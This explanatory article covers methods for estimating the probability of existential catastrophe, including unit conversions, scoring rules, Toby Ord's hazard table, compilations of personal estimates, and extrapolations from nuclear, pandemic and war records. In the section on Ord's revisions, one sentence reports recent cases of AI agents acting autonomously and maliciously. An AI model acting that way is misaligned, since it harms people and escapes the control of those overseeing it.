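# Methods for estimating the probability of existential catastrophe

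## What is being estimated, and in what units

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but a collapse of civilisation with no recovery would also qualify, as would a permanent bad state of the world, such as a global dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. No such event has happened, but philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published probabilities for one for decades. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the chance at one in six over a century. In 2022 a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions) gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100. The estimates differ partly because the forecasters disagree with Ord about the world, and partly because he was estimating a broader event over a longer period.

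People also want these numbers for different reasons. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, list three: predicting a catastrophe well enough to weigh the cost of preventing it, ranking dangers against each other, and getting people to agree that a danger deserves work. Only prediction really requires an accurate figure. Those who write to win agreement sometimes deliberately skew their estimates. Martin Hellman, for example, left some Cold War crises out of his 2008 estimate of the risk of nuclear war to avoid looking alarmist.

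### Which event

Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future still possible, hardly anything destroys it. Greaves imagines a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and has a 1% chance of eventually falling. The good future remains possible, so on this reading humanity has lost none of its potential, which seems wrong. She leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that wipes out a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, and would accept 90% or 50% as "large". Expected value here is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

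A forecaster can do little with this. Greaves herself points out that someone alive just after such a takeover could not know for certain whether it was permanent. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, also worry that people use "existential catastrophe" both as a neutral description and as a judgement of how bad something is.

Forecasting studies avoid this problem by defining outcomes by the number of people who die or survive. The main study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran in 2022 with 169 forecasters. Hadshar's summary, written with the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, gives its two thresholds: a global catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction is a fall in the population to below 5,000.

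Suppose a pandemic kills 99% of the world's 8 billion people in two years, leaving about 80 million survivors. This is a global catastrophe by a wide margin, but it is nowhere near extinction in the tournament's sense, which requires the population to fall below about 5,000. On the forecasting site Metaculus it would probably count as "(near) extinction", which according to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* requires the population to fall by at least 10% within five years and at least 95% within 25. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what the survivors' descendants manage to rebuild, perhaps over centuries. A permanent dictatorship established without bloodshed would be an existential catastrophe but would meet neither population threshold.

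Even "global catastrophe" is defined by different thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites one of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, used by the Global Challenges Foundation, of the death of 10% of humanity. The Second World War easily passes the first but, having killed about 3% of the people then alive, falls well short of the second.

The choice of outcome changes the estimate a great deal. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median domain expert (a specialist in one of the dangers or in existential risk generally) gives 20% for a global catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for extinction, while the median superforecaster gives 9% and 1%. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report on global risks, which Rowe and Beard include in their catalogue of estimates, has a larger gap.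 It gives a 5% probability of a nuclear war within a century that is severe enough that it could eventually lead to collapse, but 0.005%, a thousand times less, for one that actually causes the permanent collapse of civilisation or human extinction.

Discussions of AI use terms even more loosely. P(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a disaster on this scale, has no agreed meaning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and collapse among the outcomes people have in mind, and notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes these outcomes from one another and from a catastrophe that humanity recovers from, so that an argument for serious harm is not mistaken for an argument for extinction.

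### Date, scope and conditions

An estimate needs an end date. Ord's runs to 2120 and the tournament's to 2100, so the two would not be exactly comparable even if they defined existential catastrophe the same way.

An estimate also needs a scope, either one hazard, such as nuclear war or AI, or all hazards together. Estimates for separate hazards may not add up to the estimate for total risk. In Hadshar's figures, superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 are 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from pathogens and 0.0043% from non-human causes. Those sum to about 0.47%, but the median for total extinction risk, asked separately, is 1%. Hazards missing from the list may account for some of the difference. Medians also don't have to add up the way one person's probabilities should.

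Then there is the "if". A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The same people's median without that assumption was 0.225%. For any single forecaster the two kinds of answer fit together like this, with E for extinction and A for the arrival of the technology:

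P(E) = P(A) × P(E given A) + P(not A) × P(E given not A)

Anyone who quotes the 1% and drops the "if" has more than quadrupled the risk.

Estimators usually don't state what they assume people will do about the danger in the meantime. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, generally read estimates as assuming business as usual, with people working against a risk about as hard as they did when the estimator wrote. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk, since better technology and policy could reduce it, but they note that economic development can also make global systems more fragile.

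### From a century to a year

Some authors give a risk per year and others a risk per century. If the annual risk p is the same every year, the chance of getting through 100 years is (1 − p)^100, so the century risk is P = 1 − (1 − p)^100. Turning this round gives

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100)

For a century risk of one in six, P = 0.1667. The hundredth root of 1 − P, or 0.8333, is about 0.99818, so the annual risk is about 0.18%, or 1 in 550. Dividing P by 100 gives 0.167%, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut becomes less accurate as the risk grows. A century risk of 50% means an annual risk of 0.69%, but division gives 0.5%.

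A constant annual risk is a fair assumption for asteroid impacts, because the process barely changes in a century, but a poor one for a technology that is still developing. The superforecasters' medians show both patterns. For a nuclear catastrophe they gave 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The annual risk is therefore roughly constant, at about 0.06% until 2030, 0.07% from then to 2050 and 0.04% after that. For extinction from AI they gave 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38% by the same dates, so the annual risk rises from about 0.00001% to 0.0015% and then 0.007%. A flat average of 0.005% a year would overstate the risk in the 2020s by a factor of about 400 and understate it after 2050. Domain experts' medians for the same question imply an annual risk that peaks between 2030 and 2050.

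The assumption can also fail when the danger is constant but the forecaster is unsure how large it is. If a forecaster thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average for the first year is 0.505%. The formula then gives about 40% for the century, but the correct figure is about 32%. Each year without a catastrophe is some evidence for the lower rate, so the forecaster's annual probability should fall over time, to about 0.28% after a century without one.

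### Frequencies, models and beliefs

"4% a year" can mean quite different things depending on where it came from.

The probability being estimated may be a frequency. Rowe and Beard cite one for influenza pandemics, based on a count of about ten in 250 years. A past frequency like this is a base rate, and the cases used to calculate it are the reference class. For human extinction the count is zero, and it would be zero whatever the risk, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

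A probability estimate may be the output of a model, in which case it is only as good as the model's assumptions. Anthony Barrett and colleagues modelled accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia and got a 90% interval of 0.001% to 7% a year. If the annual probability stayed constant, the probability over a century would be between 0.1% and 99.9%. Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers tend to conclude from such a wide range that they can ignore the risk because so little is known about it. They think the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention, which seems right.

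The quantity being estimated may also be a subjective probability, or credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number. On this view, usually called Bayesian, a person starts with a prior belief and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence comes in. Almost everyone who studies existential risk accepts probabilities of this kind, though critics dispute whether they mean anything for an event that can happen only once. When evidence is scarce, the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

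A single estimate often mixes the three. Hellman's model of how a crisis like that of 1962 could lead to nuclear war starts from three possible triggering events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year. One of the three became a full crisis, so he multiplies by a third. Both factors are observed frequencies, though from a tiny sample. He puts the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, a range that rests largely on the guesses of people who took part in the Cuban missile crisis. The chance that this use grows into full-scale war is also put at 10% to 50%, based on personal estimates by President Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The product, 0.02% to 0.5% a year, looks like a measurement, although two of its four factors are opinions.

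### Calibration and the Brier score

If opinions are unavoidable, it helps to know whose to trust. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely will happen. Beard and colleagues report that most people can learn to state their own uncertainty reliably with a few hours of training, but that few of those who publish estimates of existential risk mention having had any.

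Calibration isn't sufficient. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For N forecasts it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. Lower is better, a point worth remembering because Beard and colleagues write of giving more weight to forecasters with the "highest" Brier scores.

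The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p and states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would do better by claiming certainty, with an expected penalty of 0.30 rather than 0.42 for stating 70%.

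The score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities, which is a serious weakness for the risks at issue here. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, their penalties differ by 0.0001 when it doesn't happen and by about 0.02 when it does, although the first person thought it a hundred times more likely. A logarithmic score, which is also proper, separates them much more sharply, but only if the event occurs. Testing somebody's 1% forecasts takes hundreds of questions with known answers, and nobody would be alive to score a forecast of extinction if it came true.

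### The families of methods

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They classified the methods researchers use and some they could adopt.

Analytical arguments need no evidence about any particular danger. The best known is the doomsday argument. If the present is a random point in human history, there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last fortieth of that history. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so this means a 2.5% chance that we have no more than about 5,100 years left. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century, so the estimate depends a good deal on which version is used.

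Modelling covers extrapolating from past events, building simple "toy" models, using fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a large one) or Bayesian networks (similar diagrams that also handle dependence between the parts), and adapting large scientific models, such as climate models. Subjective methods use one person's judgement or a survey of many people. Structured methods add a procedure to judgement. Some give more weight to people with better track records. Others collect anonymous answers from experts over several rounds, with feedback between rounds, as in the Delphi technique. Prediction markets let people trade on the outcome.

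Each method was rated on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the little evidence available. Uncertainty is how well it measures doubt and counters bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group could carry it out, and utility is whether the result is credible and useful to decision-makers.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
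| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
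| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method is best overall, and the strongest ones are the hardest to carry out. This probably helps explain why 45% of the sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Beard and colleagues want more structured elicitation, especially for AI, and criticize researchers for repeating badly made estimates when better ones exist.

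These ratings are informal judgements and are not very stable. In 2018, Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation high for rigour and individual opinion high for handling uncertainty. In 2020, with Fox as a third author, they changed these ratings to low and very low, respectively. The criteria had changed a little (the 2018 version gave credit for producing any useful result when uncertainty is high), but that hardly explains extrapolation's lower rating for rigour.

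The earliest of the three reviews, by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel in 2013, used nine criteria, among them the effort required, the transparency of inputs and outputs, acceptability to academics and policymakers, and accuracy in other contexts. They too declined to rank the methods overall. They advised using all of them and showing the results to a panel of experts, who would give an overall judgement. Rowe and Beard disagree, arguing that a method that suits one hazard can mislead about another. Counting past events works for natural hazards with a long record, but they think it may be worse than useless for dangers that people create. They would choose methods hazard by hazard and have each author state what the estimate is for and how much confidence it deserves. Their model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reports probability and confidence separately. "Very unlikely"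 means a probability of 0–10%, and a separate label gives the authors' confidence in the finding.

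## Published estimates and how to compare them

Ord's estimate of one in six comes from a table in *The Precipice* that lists hazards separately. Each row gives Ord's credence that the hazard will cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. In the table, "unaligned AI" means AI whose goals conflict with human values. Aird (2020) copied the rows into a database of published estimates.

| Hazard | Chance by 2120 |
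|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
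| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All hazards | 1 in 6 |

The rows and the total fit together. If the hazards are independent, humanity gets through the century only by surviving each of them, so the survival chances multiply:

0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82

The asteroid and stellar rows are too small to affect the total. The combined risk is about 18%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's one in six. Adding up the rows instead gives 19%, because it counts a century with two catastrophes twice.

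AI accounts for more than half of that 19%, and the top four rows account for 98% of it. Two of those four are catch-all categories, and Ord gives one of them, dangers that nobody has thought of yet, the same probability as engineered pandemics.

### How Ord reached the numbers

Ord explained two of the rows in a 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, which Aird quotes. For AI, he multiplied a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The 50% matches what he took to be the typical view of AI experts and the public. For the 20%, he pointed to people trying to align AI with human values, who find the work extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance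 that such a war ends humanity's potential. He had expected a higher figure and lowered it while researching the book.

Ord's factors are also judgements, although he gives reasons for them. Beard and colleagues favour breaking a risk down like this because a reader who rejects one part can replace it. James Fodor, a critic of Ord's book, did this in 2020. He put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05% over a century, 1/200 of Ord's estimate, though he considered only one route to disaster. If his figure replaces Ord's and the other risks stay the same, the total falls from 18% to about 9%. Fodor asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously and said he offered them mainly to show how much he disagreed.

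Ord warns that his figures should "show the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". AI risks of 3% and 30% are both roughly the same order of magnitude as his 10%, so by his own standard he would not be mistaken if the total were about 11% or 36% instead of one in six. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird worries that people will anchor on the numbers anyway.

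The rows also don't measure how much safer the world would be without each danger. Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, or 1.7 percentage points. That is 17 times the figure in the nuclear row, presumably because such a war would make other catastrophes more likely. He put the risk from climate change as a direct cause at 0.1%, but thought that removing it would lower total risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, since governments and campaigners could turn to other problems and international tension would ease.

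### What he changed later

Early in 2024 Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, went back over four of the hazards, mostly giving directions of change and not new probabilities.

Ord thought climate risk had fallen. Emissions were on course to fall between the two lowest of the four standard pathways used by climate scientists, well below the worst one, on which many of the direst predictions are based. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. For about 40 years the likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5°C, with roughly a one in six chance of a higher value, and much of the existential risk came from that upper tail. The new likely range was 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C. Ord points out that cutting emissions reduced the risk itself, whereas the sensitivity research showed that the risk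 had always been lower than scientists thought.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pushed back on *The Precipice Revisited*, noting that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now expects serious impacts at lower temperatures than it used to. Ord appears to have replied, accepting the point and suggesting "mixed" as a better summary for climate.

He was blunter about nuclear war, saying that the risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn. He expected stockpiles to grow. This matters to his estimate, which he had kept low partly because scientists knew of no way that a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction.

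For pandemics and AI, some changes lowered the risk and others raised it. Scientists had produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and AI was making it easier to learn how to engineer a pathogen. Language models had replaced agents trained to win games as the leading AI systems. They learn a great deal about human values from what people have written, and they aren't agents unless somebody makes them into agents. But the largest companies in the world had started racing each other on AI. The point about agents is also much less reassuring now. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

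None of this changes the total much unless the estimates for AI or engineered pandemics change. If his clearest revision, on nuclear war, means that the risk has doubled to 0.2%, the combined figure rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Other people's numbers

Scholars were publishing personal estimates well before Ord, and people who work in AI now give theirs in interviews and on social media. The early estimates below follow Aird's record. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) reports the statements by Musk, Amodei and Hubinger, and Scribner reports those by Hinton and Yampolskiy.

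| Person | Outcome | Horizon | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, philosopher, 1996 | Human extinction | 500 years | 30% or more |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher, 2002 | "existential disaster will do us in" | None given | Probably 25% or more |
| Martin Rees, astronomer, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | 50% or more |
| Paul Christiano, AI researcher, 2019 | Value the future loses because people fail to align AI | None given | About 10% |
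| Elon Musk | "annihilation" by AI | None reported | 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | AI goes "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2026 | P(doom) | None reported | 10–20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | P(doom) | None reported | 99.99% |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |

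Leslie called humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent". At a constant annual rate, a 30% risk over 500 years comes to about 7% a century, less than half of Ord's figure, although Leslie counts only extinction.

Rees put the odds of our present civilisation surviving the century at "no better than fifty-fifty". His estimate counts a collapse followed by a full recovery, which would not be an existential catastrophe. Beard and colleagues class his number as an opinion given without clear reasoning, meant as a scientist's warning. Bostrom's estimate of "25% or more" has no end date, so it is more naturally compared with Ord's undated estimate than with his one in six. Ord gave humanity about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and achieving something close to the best future open to it. The chance of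 a catastrophe at any time is then at most about 50%, which is consistent with Bostrom's estimate.

Of the AI statements, only Hubinger's specifies both an outcome and a date. Anyone who gives that outcome more than a 10% chance by 2036 must also give it more than 10% by 2100, though the 2036 estimate doesn't determine how much more. Extending his rate at a constant level gives 65% over a century, but that makes little sense if the danger is concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes people. Amodei's 25% is higher but refers to a vaguer event. Someone could easily hold both views, so the two statements don't show whether he and Hubinger disagree.

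Several of these people have said they have little confidence in such numbers. Christiano said of his estimate, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number", and added that he would give different figures if asked again. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overblown, won't give a percentage and says only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

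### How the compilations work

Anyone who wants more than a handful of estimates will probably start from a compilation, so its rules for inclusion matter. Beard and colleagues listed their 67 claims in an appendix. They included claims about extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe commonly linked to either, even some claims that leave severity unspecified. But they required a number that its author meant seriously. They therefore left out a nuclear war model that doesn't give an overall probability, and a calculation from the apparent absence of alien civilisations because its result depends on an unknown that its authors never assigned a value. They also left out an estimate that Tonn and Stiefel had made up to illustrate a method.

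Several publications cite an estimate of existential risk from a 2006 working paper by Robert Pisani, a statistician at Berkeley, but the estimate cannot be checked because Pisani never published the paper and Beard and colleagues could find no copy online.

Aird uses different criteria. His main sheet, last updated in May 2020 in the version described here, covers estimates of existential risk, meaning the chance of extinction or existential catastrophe, or the share of the future's expected value that a danger takes away. He aims to keep conditional estimates on a second sheet and lesser catastrophes on a third. He invited readers to add entries and correct his readings, and he marks which sources he has properly read. Beard and colleagues list an extinction probability from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change, which Stern chose to help set a discount rate, the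 rate at which economists mark down future benefits. Aird leaves it out because Stern didn't mean it as an estimate.

Aird also tries to put the estimates of total risk on a common scale. He lists the number of years each estimate covers and its probability, then calculates the risk per year and per century, assuming a constant rate as in the formula given earlier. Another column lists his "subjective quality weighting", which is 10 for a 2008 survey of researchers at a conference, 3 for the Metaculus forecast and 1 for each individual's estimate.

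Eight entries have enough information to convert to century figures, which range from about 1%, for the philosopher William MacAskill and for Metaculus, to 51% for Rees. Aird reports a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%. Recalculating them shows that neither uses the weights in the quality column. Applying those weights gives a mean of about 17.5%, more than half of which comes from the conference survey.

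The mean of the eight entries shouldn't be treated as confirmation of Ord's one in six. It combines estimates of extinction with estimates of the end of present civilisation, and it treats Leslie's "30% or more" as exactly 30%. Two of the entries come from versions of the doomsday argument. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's numbers, and averaging opinions that people have already adjusted towards each other counts the same evidence repeatedly. The AI researcher Rohin Shah described his figure of about 5% for one kind of AI catastrophe as his opinion before taking account of other people's views, but few of the other entries specify whether they include such an adjustment.

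Compilers of estimates also misread their sources. Aird thinks Beard and colleagues were wrong to say that the 2008 survey gave no time frame for its individual hazards. He also notes that they seem to treat one doomsday-argument estimate, 0.2% a year, as an extinction risk, although its author called it a "global catastrophic risk". He tells readers to check the original sources and admits that he may have misread some himself.

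### Three nuclear estimates on one scale

Aird's nuclear section shows how much a change of units can affect a comparison between estimates. Ord gives 0.1%, Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report gives 0.005%, and Dave Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, gives 0.29%. Ord's and Denkenberger's estimates look close, about a factor of three apart.

But Denkenberger's figure is per year, while the others cover a century. It is also the expected share of humanity's long-term potential that nuclear war destroys, so a war that halves the potential counts as half a catastrophe. Pamlin and Armstrong count only permanent collapse or extinction. The simplest common definition is Denkenberger's expected loss, taken over 100 years. If each of the catastrophes that the others count destroys all of humanity's potential, and lesser wars destroy none, their figures stay as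 they are. Denkenberger's becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0029)^100 ≈ 25%

Putting estimates on one scale can increase the differences between them. Here, the threefold difference from Ord's estimate grows to about 250-fold, and the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest grows from 58 to about 5,000.

The remaining disagreement is real, and it appears to be about what would happen after a major war. Pamlin and Armstrong give a 5% chance of a war severe enough to risk collapse, which matches Ord's 5% for a full-scale war. But Ord gives such a war a 2% chance of ending humanity's potential, while Pamlin and Armstrong's numbers imply 0.1%. This accounts for the whole factor of 20 between their estimates.

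Denkenberger and Ord must disagree about the probability of war itself. A war can't destroy more than all of humanity's potential, so Denkenberger's expected loss of 25% requires at least a 25% chance of war, five times Ord's figure. Denkenberger took his annual probability of war from the model by Barrett and colleagues, which has a very wide range, and his estimate of the damage from a survey he sent to 31 researchers. Seven replied, including Denkenberger. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, adapted Barrett's model and got 0.051% a year, or about 5% a century.

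Some estimates are far lower than any of these. In the forum discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, a commenter, Vasco, puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, roughly a million times below Ord's estimate. Vasco counts only extinction, but that can hardly explain a factor of a million. Another commenter objects that the figure requires extraordinary confidence in one model, and that giving almost any weight to a less optimistic model would make the estimate much higher. The arithmetic supports this. A one in a thousand chance that the true rate is one in a million a year already contributes 1 in a billion to the average, about 170 times Vasco's whole estimate. Vasco replies that a model's predictions should affect how much weight it gets, and that the record of past conflicts counts against models that predict a high risk of extinction. That is a fair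 reason to give those models a low weight, but Vasco's figure requires a weight of almost zero.

### Tracing the Lancet Commission's figures

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a report identifying 17 threats to health this century. It singled out two as having "extinction potential" before 2100: malicious AI, including the use of AI to make biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) explains that the commission set asteroids and supervolcanoes aside as too unlikely this century. The commission also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

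At the launch, Natalia Kanem, who co-chairs the Commission, spoke of a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century". The estimates behind this for AI are 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. Anderson traces them to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Anderson gives no corresponding figures for nuclear war.

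The AI figures were therefore four years old when the Commission published them, and counting them as new evidence alongside the tournament's would be a mistake. The Commission also applies them to malicious AI, whereas the tournament asked about extinction from AI. Malicious AI excludes a system that escapes human control without anyone intending harm. If forecasters attributed much of the risk to such systems, their estimates for malicious use alone would be lower.

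## Extrapolating from the record of past events

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Dividing zero uses by the 81 years since then gives an annual risk of zero, which hardly anyone believes. To get a more sensible estimate, a forecaster has to add an assumption that doesn't come from the record.

The oldest such method is Laplace's rule of succession. After n trials with s events, the rule puts the chance of an event in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 81 years and no nuclear wars, this is 1/83, or 1.2% a year. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that the rule follows from a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely before anyone looks at the record. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a war and one without.

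The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, adds half an imaginary war and half an imaginary year of peace. The estimate is then 0.5/82, or about 0.6% a year. Statisticians like this prior because it gives consistent answers whichever scale they use for the unknown probability. But switching to it halves the estimated risk without any new evidence about nuclear weapons.

Calculating an upper bound on the annual risk doesn't require a prior. If the annual risk is p, the chance of 81 years without the event is (1 − p)^81, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%. (The usual shortcut, 3/n, gives 3.7%.) If the risk were higher, a record this long without the event would be less than 5% likely. Risks of 1% and one in a million are equally compatible with this bound, so it isn't a best guess.

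The uniform prior starts from an average risk of 50% a year, which few people would have defended in 1945. Somebody who starts at 10% instead, with a prior worth ten imaginary years, one of them with a war, ends at 1/91, or 1.1%, close to Laplace's answer. Somebody who starts at 1 in 1,000, with a prior worth a thousand imaginary years, ends at 1 in 1,081. So 81 quiet years are strong evidence against a very high risk but provide little evidence for choosing between low ones, where the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

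The estimate also depends on the length of a trial. If the 81 years count as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a one in three chance of nuclear war in the next 81 years. With annual trials, it gives almost one in two. Sevilla and Erdil remove this dependence by treating time as continuous. After T years with no events, their formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + t/T) that the next t years will also have none. With T = 81 and t = 100, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century is 100/181, or 55%. They warn that the formula still includes an imaginary event, and that it gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

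Ord's 5% for the coming century is far lower, but he was estimating the risk of a full-scale war, and the count here covers the use of even one weapon. The count also treats 1962 like any other year in which no weapon was used, whereas models that split the path to war into steps can use near misses as evidence. It also assumes that the risk was the same in all 81 years, although arsenals and alliances changed enormously, so those years may not form a proper reference class.

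### From smaller disasters to larger ones

Another approach is to study smaller events of the same kind and extrapolate to larger ones. This works best if the sizes follow a power law, in which the chance of an event exceeding size x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, so huge events are rare but far more likely than under a bell curve.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. It excludes later epidemics because vaccines and treatments may have cut them short. It defines intensity as deaths per year divided by world population. In the tail of the fitted distribution, the probability of exceeding a given intensity is proportional to that intensity to the power −0.71, so epidemics at least ten times as intense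 are only about five times as rare.

The most extreme event in the record is the influenza of 1918–1920, which killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. At the rate at which new epidemics appeared between 2000 and 2019, Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic at least that intense once every 400 years. Killing everyone within a year would take an intensity about 175 times higher. If the power law held that far, such an epidemic would be about 40 times rarer, occurring once every 16,000 years. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extrapolate in a similar way and estimate that a pandemic killing most of the world's population now recurs in less than 12,000 years on average, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive.

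There is good reason to doubt the last part of that line. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and at one extinction per 16,000 years the chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 270,000. Early humans were probably protected by living in small, scattered groups, so their survival doesn't fully refute the extrapolation. But *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives other reasons to expect extinction-level epidemics to be rarer than the line implies. A disease would have to reach remote populations and overcome rare genetic resistance, and there is often an evolutionary trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how easily it spreads. None of these arguments applies to an epidemic that kills one person in 200.

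For wars, Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The tail they fitted is so heavy that it implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than there are. They therefore rescaled the death tolls so that the whole world population (7.2 billion at the time) mapped to infinity, fitted the distribution on that scale and converted the results back. With past deaths scaled up to today's population, they estimated that wars with more than 145,000 deaths kill 37 million people on average. This is about twice the average in the record, which is too short to contain a fair share of the worst wars.

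The worst conflict in the data, from China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of the people then alive. Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values imply a probability of extinction, though they don't calculate one themselves. About 1 in 200 of the wars above the threshold would kill at least 19% of humanity, and about 1 in 3,000 would leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the 2022 forecasting tournament's definition of extinction. No war has fallen between those two points, and the second figure depends on how Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale near its upper end.

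The data also have problems. Cirillo and Taleb note that the toll of 13 million for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China could be ten times too high, and that historians' labels often lump separate wars together, as may well be true of the decades-long Three Kingdoms conflict. They report that the tail stays about as heavy when they vary the death tolls or drop up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random.

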